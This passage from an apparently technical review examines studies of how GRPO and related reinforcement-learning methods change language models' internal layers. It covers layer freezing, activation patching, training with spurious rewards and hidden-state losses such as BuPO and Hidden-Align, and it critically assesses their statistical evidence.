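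The disagreement between Du and colleagues and Nagar and Tan has a similar source. Both trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, so the choice of model can't explain it. A feature's average activation can stay constant while the feature comes to represent something else. Suppose that before training a feature's activation is 2 on boards where X moves next and 0 on the others, and that after training it is 2 on boards late in the game and 0 on early ones. If X moves next on half of the boards and half are late in the game, the average is 1 both times and the drift is zero, even though a map of the boards would look completely different. The small drift that Du and colleagues found at layer 13 doesn't rule out such a reorganization.

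The task may matter as well. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the model has to work out the state of the board from the prompt, and progress through the game is closely related to which moves remain. In Du and colleagues' mathematics training, the model had to learn to format its output by putting its answer inside a particular wrapper. The first kind of task plausibly changes middle layers more and the second changes late layers more, but no study in the table trained one model on both and applied the same measure.

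### Whether the changes improved the answers

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that a particular change in the model caused the gain in accuracy. Training alters many things at once, and some hidden states may change only as a side effect. A change could even have reduced accuracy while others outweighed it. To attribute the gain to one change, researchers have to make that change on its own or undo it.

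Du and colleagues first took the directions of the features that GRPO had strengthened and added them to the original model's hidden states at layer 27. They measured strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer inside the wrapper used in training, and lenient accuracy, which counts a correct answer with or without the wrapper.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Responses with the wrapper |
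|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with added directions | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The paper describes this as recovering around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, although in these figures the altered model slightly exceeds the trained one. Random directions did not have the same effect, so the added directions do influence the output, but they mostly improved the wrapper around the answer. The 95% confidence intervals for lenient accuracy overlap widely, from 20% to 36% for the original model and from 26% to 42% for the altered one, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions improved the mathematics.

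After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. To find the source of mathematical ability, Du and colleagues identified a separate set of features related to arithmetic. Removing these from a trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 0.06 of a gain of 0.34, so activating them is not enough to reproduce what the trained model learned.

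Some of the same changes occur without training. Giving the original model a few worked examples in the prompt shifted its features in a way that partly resembled the drift from reinforcement learning (correlation 0.46). The examples raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training. Formatting and familiarity with the task may therefore explain most of the gain on easy problems but a smaller share on hard ones.

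Nagar and Tan tested their Tic-Tac-Toe model with activation patching. They chose 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied the hidden state at the answer position from one board's run into the other's. With patching at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with a hidden state from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 made no difference. Shifting the hidden states along a middle-layer direction corresponding to whose turn it was didn't change the moves either.

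They conclude that the model determines its move in the late layers and not from the reorganized middle ones. The patching result doesn't fully support the second half, because the experiment replaced the hidden state only at the answer position. After a patch at layer 13, the later layers can still use attention to read the original board from earlier tokens. The reorganized hidden states at those tokens might therefore contribute to the move even though the patch has no effect.

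Jha and colleagues froze Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used GRPO to train only a multiplier for each channel. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.5% to 70.0% with multipliers on all channels, to 69.4% with multipliers on only the less active channels, and to 65.1% with multipliers on only the strongly active ones. The strongly active group is much smaller, but multipliers on an equal number of less active channels still raised accuracy to 67.5%. This is better evidence than drift that adjusting the less active channels can improve answers. However, training here could only rescale channels, and ordinary GRPO may achieve its gains in another way.

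The changes are also hard to attribute to training on final answers because the rewards covered more than whether the answer was correct. Du and colleagues' reward required the wrapper, Nagar and Tan's included legality and format, and Tang and colleagues' included a formatting bonus. Features for step breaks and answer markers might have grown stronger because the reward favored a format, or because a clearer layout led to more correct answers. Comparing the model before and after a single training run can't separate these explanations. Doing so would take another run from the same starting weights with a different reward.

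## Controlled experiments that freeze layers or change the reward

To attribute an internal change to the outcome reward, researchers need two training runs that start from the same weights and differ in only one respect. They can vary which layers are trained, which reward the rollouts receive, or how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. The prompts, learning rate and number of updates must stay the same.

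Freezing a layer tests whether the gain in accuracy requires changing that layer's weights. It can't show whether the change depended on the reward being right, which takes a second run with a different reward. Let $\Delta h_\ell^{\text{correct}}$ be the change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ on a fixed text after training on correct rewards, and let $\Delta h_\ell^{\text{random}}$ be the change after an otherwise identical run on random rewards. The part that reflects information about correctness is

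$$\Delta h_\ell^{\text{correct}} - \Delta h_\ell^{\text{random}}$$

Comparing models trained with different rewards cancels out any change that both rewards produce. The remaining difference can be attributed to the reward only if it is larger than the difference between two runs with the same reward and different random seeds.

### Freezing the lower half of a text model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Local Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO while freezing the lower 14 of its 28 layers. In another version, the lower half could learn, but the reward's gradient stopped at the midpoint. An added loss trained the lower half so that a small network could reconstruct the original token vectors from its output. This loss contains no information about the reward. The scores are averages over three runs:

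| Training | GSM8K | Average of six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.47 | 69.47 |
| Reward trains all layers | 88.70 | 69.65 |
| Reward trains the upper half, lower half frozen | 87.56 | 68.66 |
| Reward trains the upper half, reconstruction loss trains the lower half | 89.09 | 70.32 |

With its lower 14 layers (half the total) frozen, the model still achieved 78% of the usual gain on GSM8K. For any fixed text, the hidden states in those layers were exactly the same as before training. Ordinary GRPO changed the weights in both halves, so much of that change was unnecessary for the gain.

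The remaining difference of 1.14 points may be noise. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues randomly changed the lower half of the original model by about 0.00002%, and its GSM8K score fell by 1.46 points. They take this as a sign that small changes in early layers can matter. But a change that small should barely affect what the model computes, so the drop may instead come from instability in the benchmark score.

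Other models also improved with the reward's gradient blocked at the midpoint. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 69.67 to 82.40 with the block and to 82.02 without it. Qwen3-4B rose from 85.14 to 88.63 with the block and to 88.35 without it. Each evaluation prompt included four worked examples, so the models probably gained more than familiarity with the answer format.

These results concern grade-school mathematics, and the lower layers might need to change more for a harder or less familiar task. Nagar and Tan, whose model was learning Tic-Tac-Toe, saw the most reorganization around layer 12, in the lower half of a 28-layer model. The freezing experiment also leaves layers 15 to 28 free to learn, so it can't show whether the gain came from the layers just above the midpoint or near the output.

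### Training a single layer

Researchers can also freeze everything except one layer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *Is One Layer Enough?* and found that reinforcement learning on a single layer can match training all the parameters. They also found that the improvements were concentrated in particular middle layers.

Training a single layer may be sufficient for the full gain without being necessary for it. If training either layer 12 or layer 16 alone gives the full gain, freezing one while training the other doesn't reduce it. Single-layer training therefore shows where a model can adapt, but not where it does adapt when all its layers are trained.

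A layer's activations can change even when its weights are frozen. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The main model, π0.5, has 18 layers for vision and language and another 18 for actions. Training one late action layer, with about 1% of the parameters that full training would update, gave comparable success on five simulated tasks. The frozen layers above it then received different inputs, so their attention also shifted from language tokens toward action tokens.

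The choice of layer mattered more in the vision-language part than in the action part. On one task, the final success rate ranged from 48.67% to 92.89% depending on which vision-language layer the researchers trained, compared with 88.00% to 95.33% for the action layers. The robot model learned by imitating actions that a separate, reward-trained system had helped to select, so the result is only loosely analogous to RLVR.

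Evidence also suggests that learning under GRPO is spread across many layers when all of them can learn. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) examined training through adapters, small trainable matrices added to each layer. The 30% of layers with the largest gradients accounted for only 35.7% of the total, close to an even split. The paper contrasts this with an earlier result for supervised fine-tuning, where the top 30% accounted for more than 80%. Shrinking the adapters in layers with small gradients lowered evaluation accuracy but did not change the reward during training.

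This is consistent with the single-layer result and suggests that the size of a layer's gradient is a poor guide to whether the layer matters.

### Swapping and freezing layers in visual reasoning

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, combined layer freezing with layer swaps. They studied three published training recipes for Qwen vision-language models (OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1), each of which uses supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. They divided the 28 language layers into early, middle and late groups, then copied groups from the final model into the one that had only supervised fine-tuning.

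They measured reasoning as accuracy on text-only mathematics problems. To measure what they call vision-to-reasoning alignment, they gave the model a mathematics problem with an image, then gave it the same problem with a black image and a written description of the original. The score is the share of problems that the model solved both times. The table gives the change from the supervised model in percentage points, with alignment first and reasoning second:

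| Layers copied from the final model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and late | +4, +3 | +5, +1 | +3, +4 |
| Early and middle | +8, 0 | +4, +4 | +2, +3 |
| Early only | +2, −5 | +10, +19 | 0, +4 |
| All | +6, 0 | +8, +2 | +3, +7 |

Copying the middle and late layers was the only partial swap that improved both scores in all three recipes, and Li and colleagues conclude that the useful changes are in those layers. But the evidence for that location is weak. Copying the early and middle layers never reduced either score. In MMR1, copying the early layers alone raised reasoning by 19 points, compared with 2 points for the full model. That hybrid outperformed both of its source models on reasoning, which suggests that the scores are noisy or that mixing layers has its own effects.

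Li and colleagues trained with the OpenMMReasoner recipe, freezing one group of layers at a time. They measured alignment, reasoning and vision, with vision scored as the share of questions that the model answered correctly with the image but not with a black image.

| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
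| All layers trained | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| Early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| Middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| Late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

With the late layers frozen, reasoning rose from 26 to 34 and alignment rose by 6 points. Full training raised reasoning by the same amount and alignment by 8 points. These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that freezing the late layers eliminates the improvements. Freezing the early layers did not reduce either gain. The late layers may contribute something to alignment, but the model could improve its reasoning without changing them.

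Even the small differences are uncertain because each update used very few rollouts and the table has no error bars. The supervised OpenMMReasoner model scores 26 on reasoning here but 78 in the swap experiment, which makes the two sets of results hard to combine.

The findings may not apply to text-only models. In all three recipes, reinforcement learning increased attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens, mostly in the middle and late layers. A text-only model has no image tokens, so its training might change different layers.

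### Wrong and random rewards

Earlier research had found that Qwen2.5-Math models improve on standard benchmarks even when trained with rewards that are random, depend only on format or favor wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They suspected that the models had memorized some benchmark answers during pretraining and that training with these rewards made the answers easier to retrieve.

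The first test gave models part of a benchmark question and checked whether they could complete it and produce the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B showed signs of memorization, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not.

Yan and colleagues then measured perplexity after 50, 100 and 150 training updates that rewarded wrong answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math's perplexity fell on the correct answers but rose on the full text, so the model was becoming more likely to produce the answers while getting worse at predicting the text around them. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

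They treated questions that the model answered correctly only after training as leaked. To find the layers involved, they compared these with questions on which its performance was stable. They copied activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer. Copying MLP activations recovered more accuracy than copying attention activations. The recovery stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, the recovery was very low at every layer.

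Patching alone doesn't single out the middle of the network, because recovery was high in early layers too. A linear probe provided further evidence by separating leaked from stable questions best at layer 20. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of memorized answers and that later layers adapt to the resulting signal.

Their evidence for adaptation is less direct. They replaced parts of each layer's MLP with average or random weights and measured how much the output changed. For two of the three parts, the effect peaked around layers 21 and 22. This shows that the output depends on those weights, but not that training changed them the most.

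The strongest test put the original MLP weights back into some layers of the trained model. It used the leaked questions from two benchmarks:

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained on spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. Accuracy stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench, which the researchers used as a leak-free benchmark, so restoring these layers did not damage the model's mathematical ability in general. However, keeping the new weights only in layers 18 to 22 and restoring the rest gave 46% on MinervaMath, below the original model's 50%, so these layers were not enough to reproduce the gain.

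The original model's 78% is also surprising, since the researchers had selected questions that it got wrong. The model may often have been able to solve these questions and missed them by chance in the selection run. If so, memorization explains less of the improvement than we would expect from how the questions were selected.

Another experiment reduced the activity of 50 neurons at layer 19 whenever a probe flagged a question as leaked. The probe flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, and no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. With the intervention, the model lost 19 of its correct answers on MATH-500 but kept most of them. This supports a causal role for the middle layers on some leaked questions.

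A random reward carries no information about which token is better. In the earlier two-token example, the chance of reward is the same after either token ($q_1 = q_2$), so the average gradient $p_1 p_2 (q_2 - q_1)$ is zero. Any consistent change must come from something else in the training, possibly the clipping that limits how far GRPO can move a token's probability in one update. Rewards for format or wrong answers do carry information, but not about how to reach the right answer.

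An internal change under RLVR therefore isn't necessarily caused by the reward's information about correctness. Many of the before-and-after studies used Qwen2.5 models without a comparison run on random rewards, which might have produced some of the same changes.

Yan and colleagues compared the trained model's internals with the original model's, not with those of a model trained on correct rewards, so their study can't show which internal changes correct rewards would add. On LiveMathBench, the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that some gains come from a shared effect such as learning to format solutions.

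### The same reward with a different training rule

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) kept the reward fixed and changed how training used it. They built an artificial task in which a model shortens a string of letters by applying rewriting rules. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". A program can check every step the model writes.

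They pretrained a 12-layer transformer on single-rule steps and then trained it with either GRPO or rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce only its successful rollouts. Both methods used the same prompts, four rollouts per prompt and the same binary reward. A solution received the reward if it was properly formatted and ended in the right letter, whether or not its intermediate steps were valid.

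Solving the hard problems one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster than GRPO at first, but then leveled off. The model trained with GRPO kept improving and learned to solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

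It did so by developing valid shortcuts. Some combined consecutive rules, for example by rewriting "bae" directly as "a", and others applied independent rules at the same time. The consecutive shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single-rule steps by about update 12,500. Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

The difference comes from how each method treats failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, and a certain shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out clipping and the drift penalty, Abdulsalam and colleagues show that GRPO's push toward the shortcut is proportional to

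$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If two of four rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. GRPO therefore makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the shortcut from the successful rollout. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would initially push the model in the same direction. They differ because real training repeatedly updates on small groups.

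The shortcuts also depended on the pretraining data, emerging reliably only when it contained many runs of consecutive shortening steps. Data with a similar share of shortening steps, but fewer in a row, did not have the same effect.

The researchers observed the shortcuts only as steps in the written solutions and did not compare hidden states or weights between the two methods. A model that writes "a" straight after "bae" no longer writes the intermediate result, so its computation must have changed. It could have learned to apply two rules within its layers, or it could have memorized that "bae" becomes "a".

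A follow-up with Qwen3-4B makes pure memorization a less likely explanation. The model simplified logic circuits whose variable names changed from problem to problem. Training had required two shortcuts, and after GRPO the model applied them correctly on all 42 circuits where they fit. It also correctly applied a related shortcut that training had never required on 7 of the 9 circuits where it fit. It never used a structurally different shortcut that fit 11 circuits. The experiment had no rejection fine-tuning run, so it doesn't show whether the new strategies came from GRPO's use of failures.

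*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compared the representations that QwenVL-2.5-3B learned from GRPO with those it learned from supervised fine-tuning. Both runs lasted 1,500 steps and otherwise used the same settings. The comparison tested the model's vision encoder, which processes images before the language layers. The encoder from the GRPO run scored 1.93 percentage points higher on ImageNet classification and 1.83 points higher on dividing images into regions.

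The training method can therefore affect representations well before the output, at least in an image encoder. But the two runs also used different training text. A third run on the model's own successful rollouts would help separate the effect of the text from the effect of learning from failures.

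## Training experiments that optimize hidden layers directly

If outcome-only training leaves useful structure in a model's hidden states unused, then adding a loss on those states should improve the model's answers. Two methods test this using only the right-or-wrong label that ordinary training already has. Bottom-up Policy Optimization (BuPO) rewards the token predictions of one chosen layer. Hidden-Align makes the hidden states of correct rollouts more alike. (POISE, the method in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), and SHEAR use readings from hidden states to adjust the reward signal instead.)

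Either method could improve scores even if the hidden states held no unused information, because an extra loss also changes how fast different layers learn and can make training more or less stable. Comparisons with simpler changes to training therefore matter as much as the main scores.

### Treating a layer as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. A language model's actions are tokens, so its policy is the distribution it samples from. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, get such a distribution from any layer $\ell$ by applying the unembedding to its hidden state:

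$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

They call this an internal layer policy. It is the logit lens without the rescaling step that normally comes before $W_U$. To describe how the distribution develops with depth, they measured its entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one token is certain:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_k p^{\ell}_k \log p^{\ell}_k$$

Entropy was high in the early layers of every model and close to zero at the top. In the Llama models it stayed high until the last three layers and then dropped abruptly, while in the Qwen models it fell gradually. The MLPs of Qwen3-4B raised entropy in layers 1 to 6, barely changed it in layers 7 to 26 and lowered it in layers 27 to 36. Tan and colleagues interpret these three stages as exploring possible answers, integrating knowledge and converging on a prediction.

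Entropy cannot establish that interpretation, because without the rescaling step it depends on the length of the hidden state as well as its direction. Logits of (1, 0) give an entropy of 0.58. If a layer makes the state five times longer without changing its direction, the logits become (5, 0) and the entropy falls to 0.04, even though the tokens are ranked the same. Some of the apparent convergence could come from hidden states that grow longer with depth.

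Studies also disagree about whether training changes these patterns. Tan and colleagues found little difference between Qwen3-4B and its base version, and concluded that reinforcement learning and other post-training leave the patterns mostly as they were after pretraining. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) reports a large difference in other models. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy dropped below 2.5 by layer 10. In a version trained with reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 until between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same contrast. Within a single base model, entropy also tended to stay high into deeper layers when the response was correct, but this predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

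### How BuPO rewards one layer

BuPO begins like GRPO. The full model writes the rollouts, and each rollout gets its usual advantage $A$. For the first few updates, however, the loss uses the chosen layer's probabilities instead of the model's. If $y$ is the sampled token and $\rho$ is the layer's current probability for $y$ divided by its probability before the update, training maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big)$$

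averaged over tokens and rollouts. The clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho$ far from 1. After this stage, ordinary GRPO takes over for the rest of training.

Unlike ordinary GRPO, BuPO first gives a chosen layer, such as layer 6 of Qwen3-4B, its own target by training it to favor the tokens in successful rollouts. This stage updates the chosen layer, every layer below it and the unembedding, but not the layers above.

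The average gradient shows what this target contains. At some point in a rollout, let $p_k$ be the full model's probability for token $k$ and $q_k$ the chance of a correct final answer after that token. Let $V = \sum_k p_k q_k$ be the chance of success from this point, and let $b$ be the baseline. If we leave out clipping and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average gradient on the layer's logit for token $k$ is

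$$p_k (q_k - V) + (V - b)\,(p_k - p^{\ell}_k)$$

The first term favors tokens that lead to success more often than average, as ordinary training does at the output. The second term is absent from ordinary training because it vanishes at the output, where $p^{\ell}_k$ equals $p_k$. It pulls the layer's prediction toward the full model's prediction when the rollout is going better than the baseline and pushes it away when the rollout is going worse, regardless of whether token $k$ is a good choice.

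Suppose two tokens are equally good, so the first term is zero. The full model gives one of them a probability of 0.9, and layer 6 gives it 0.1. With a baseline of 0.5 and a 75% chance of success, the gradient on that token's logit is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. With a 25% chance of success, it is −0.2. BuPO therefore partly trains an early layer to match the last one on text whose chance of success is above the baseline, without any new information about correctness.

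When Tan and colleagues trained layer 6 of Qwen3-4B directly, its hidden states became more similar to those of the highest layers. They call this feature refinement and suggest that the lower layers acquire high-level reasoning features early. An early layer could also come to resemble a late one by learning to predict the next token, which need not involve better reasoning.

### What BuPO gained

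Tan and colleagues trained four models on 5,000 mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over AMC 2023, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B scored 58.51 after 30 BuPO updates followed by GRPO, compared with 55.08 after GRPO alone and 47.44 before training. The score fell to 42.11 with 50 BuPO updates and to 9.89 with 70, and switching to GRPO afterward did not restore it.

The second gradient term may help explain the collapse. Its pull toward the full model's prediction fades as the layer gets closer to that prediction, but its push away doesn't fade in the same way, because the gradient for a token the full model favors stays negative even after the layer's probability for that token reaches zero. In the experiments, layer 6 stayed close to the later layers at first, then drifted away from them as the full model got worse at predicting text.

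The best layer differed between models. In this table, the number in parentheses is the layer that BuPO optimized:

| Model | Layers | GRPO | BuPO, early layer | BuPO, intermediate layer | BuPO, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 55.08 | 58.51 (6) | 57.98 (26) | 58.34 (35) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 64.23 | 66.36 (6) | 53.56 (21) | 60.66 (35) |
| Llama-OctoThinker-3B | 28 | 18.58 | 4.43 (6) | 6.89 (16) | 19.59 (26) |
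| Llama-OctoThinker-8B | 32 | 24.11 | 4.27 (6) | 4.03 (16) | 27.79 (30) |

In Qwen3-4B, the choice of layer hardly mattered. In Qwen3-8B, only layer 6 beat GRPO. In the two Llama-based models, only a layer near the top beat GRPO, and optimizing that layer trains almost the whole network, much as GRPO does. The layers closest to the middle (layer 21 of 36, layer 16 of 28 and layer 16 of 32) scored far below GRPO in all three models where the researchers tried them. These results give little support to the idea that the middle layers in particular already contain structure that a reward could bring out, but they don't rule it out, because a middle layer may tolerate fewer updates than an early one.

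Tan and colleagues' rule was to choose the last layer whose MLP raises entropy. This was the best of the three tested layers in all four models. If they had fixed the rule beforehand, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 81. But the paper also describes the rule as a pattern that the best layers turned out to share, so the rule may be partly based on these results and needs to be tested on new models.

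Tan and colleagues also tested a simpler change to GRPO, training Qwen3-4B with a tenth of the usual learning rate in every layer above layer 6. This model scored 58.12, achieving 89% of BuPO's gain without applying a loss to any hidden layer. Freezing the first six layers gave 55.65, about the same as GRPO. In the smaller Llama-based model, BuPO scored 19.59, but the reduced learning rate gave only 17.95, less than GRPO. There the reduction applied only to the few layers above layer 26, so it was a different kind of change.

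The main gains persisted across three random seeds. On average, BuPO beat GRPO by 3.77 points on Qwen3-4B, 2.53 on Qwen3-8B and 3.62 on the larger Llama-based model, and most scores varied by less than a point between seeds. The reported gain of 1.95 on the smaller Llama-based model probably contains an error, because it relies on an AIME 2025 score of 3.86, while the main results give 0.42. If the decimal point is misplaced, the gain is about 1.1.

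The tests of different layers and numbers of updates have no such error estimates. The results also depend on leaving out the rescaling step. With it restored, BuPO averaged 56.79 on Qwen3-4B and 63.96 on Qwen3-8B, slightly below GRPO.

### Pulling correct rollouts together

Hidden-Align changes hidden states without decoding them into tokens. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, start from the observation that correct rollouts of the same prompt have similar hidden states near the answer. At the last layer, the cosine similarity between the rollouts' hidden states was about 0.4 during the reasoning, about 0.84 at the token just before the marker that opens the answer (the "anchor token"), and above 0.9 within the answer.

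They added a loss that raises this similarity. If $C$ is the set of correct rollouts in a group and $h_i$ is the last-layer hidden state at the anchor token of rollout $i$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \text{mean}_{\,i<j \in C}\, \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

Training minimizes the usual DAPO loss plus 0.001 times this one. A group needs at least two correct rollouts to contribute. With $\hat h$ for a hidden state scaled to length 1, the gradient of one similarity is

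$$\frac{\partial \cos(h_i, h_j)}{\partial h_i} = \frac{\hat h_j - \cos(h_i, h_j)\, \hat h_i}{\lVert h_i \rVert}$$

This vector is at right angles to $h_i$, so a small step along it turns the state toward $h_j$ and barely changes its length. The gradient shrinks as the states become more similar. For states of length 1, its length is 0.54 at a similarity of 0.84 and 0.31 at 0.95. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why the loss should not work on answer tokens, which are already too similar.

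Like BuPO, the method uses no new information about correctness. It adds only the assumption that different routes to the same right answer should end in the same internal state.

On eight mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 37.37 to 41.20, Qwen3-4B from 51.97 to 58.16 and Qwen3-14B from 60.26 to 65.68, compared with DAPO alone. Wang and colleagues then varied the method on Qwen3-4B, using four of the benchmarks:

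| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO alone | 41.74 |
| Hidden-Align (layer 36, anchor token, weight 0.001) | 49.68 |
| Same loss at layer 16 | 43.85 |
| Same loss at layer 24 | 43.88 |
| Same loss at layer 28 | 43.22 |
| Same loss at layer 32 | 44.19 |
| Same loss on the output logits | 42.63 |
| Same loss at the answer | 42.96 |
| Weight 0.0005 | 43.76 |
| Weight 0.005 | 40.43 |
| Push all rollouts apart | 45.25 |

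Applying the loss at an intermediate layer raised the score by only 1.5 to 2.5 points over DAPO, while applying it at the last layer raised it by 7.9. This gap may partly reflect tuning rather than depth, because the researchers tuned the loss weight for layer 36 and reused it at other layers. The gradient formula divides by the length of the hidden state, so the same weight has a different effect at different depths. Halving the weight at layer 36 reduced the score to 43.76, about the level of the intermediate layers. Those layers might do better with weights tuned for them.

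The result for logits also doesn't settle whether the useful signal is specific to hidden states, though Wang and colleagues take it as evidence that it is. Apart from rescaling, the logits are a linear function of the last hidden state, but cosine similarity can behave very differently on the two. For example, logits of (10, 11) and (11, 10) favor different tokens but have a cosine of 0.995, because adding a constant to every logit raises the cosine without affecting the probabilities. If the model's logits share a large constant, their cosine is already close to 1, so the loss can do little to align them further.

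### Why the last layer is a puzzle

Wang and colleagues suggest that Hidden-Align helps the model form a single representation of the correct decision, without details of how the model reached it. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the architecture. When the model writes the answer, it can attend to the anchor token's hidden states from every layer except the last. The state after the last layer, layer 36, goes only to the unembedding to predict the next token. At the anchor, the next token is the marker that opens the answer, which is the same whatever the answer is.

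The loss can affect the answer's digits only by changing the model's weights, because the digits never depend directly on the vector that the loss aligns. If a cleaner decision state helped the model write its answer, aligning layer 24 or 32 should have helped more, because later tokens can attend to those states.

Chance is another possible explanation, because the paper reports no repeated training runs. The full method's score of 49.68 appears to come from one run, which serves as the reference in every comparison. The researchers tried 18 variants, changing the loss, position, layer or weight, and 17 of them scored between 35.86 and 45.25. If the reference run was lucky, each of its settings would look like the only right choice. Thirteen of the variants also beat DAPO, including one whose loss pushes all rollouts apart, nearly the opposite of what Hidden-Align does, so the DAPO run may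 have been somewhat unlucky.

However, the method outperformed DAPO at three model sizes, so chance would have to favor it each time to explain the gains. The researchers used validation accuracy to select the best checkpoint for every configuration, including the baseline, but this selection still raises scores most in runs that fluctuate most. Accuracy declined after about 200 updates under both methods, while the clustering of correct rollouts under DAPO broke down only around updates 400 to 500, too late to explain the difference between the selected checkpoints.

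BuPO and Hidden-Align both improved accuracy on math problems, but neither gives clear evidence of wasted information in the middle layers. Both results come from the teams that developed the methods.

### Losses that bring in more information

Other researchers take the targets for the hidden-state loss from a teacher model that has more information than the student. They run the teacher on text the student generated and train the student to reproduce the teacher's hidden states. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, with extra information in its prompt.

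*PR-OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to agents that carry out household tasks in a text environment, ALFWorld, and shop on a simulated website, WebShop. After each attempt, the model reads what happened, writes a short list of lessons, and rereads its attempt with the lessons in the prompt. Adding the lessons changed the hidden states of more than 80% of the response tokens but changed the probabilities of fewer than a quarter of them.

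The training loss compares the two readings at every layer. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ without the lessons and $h^{*}_{\ell,t}$ is the state with them, the loss is the average over layers and tokens of

$$2 - 2\cos\big(g_\ell(h_{\ell,t}),\, h^{*}_{\ell,t}\big)$$

where $g_\ell$ is a small network, the projector, that training adds for each layer and then discards. In one version, the researchers left it out. All versions continued from a model that had already trained with GRPO for 100 updates. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld in percent:

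| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.4 | 43.8 |
| GRPO plus matching of token probabilities | 57.8 | not tested |
| GRPO plus matching of hidden states, no projector | 72.7 | 36.7 |
| GRPO plus matching of hidden states, with projector | 71.1 | 46.9 |

For the larger model, training on the teacher's hidden states worked much better than training on the same teacher's token probabilities. This result comes closer to demonstrating unused information than BuPO or Hidden-Align does. But the information comes from the lessons, which include how the episode ended, so the result shows that hidden states can transmit it, not that the student's own states already contained it.

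The evidence is also limited, because each configuration had one training run and 128 test episodes. The 4.7-point gain over GRPO on the larger model is a difference of six episodes, though the gains on WebShop were larger, at 11.7 and 14.0 points. For the larger model on ALFWorld without the projector, the student's and teacher's states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.994 at the end of training, and the loss had changed by less than 0.01 since it was introduced. It is therefore uncertain whether closer matching explains the improvement.

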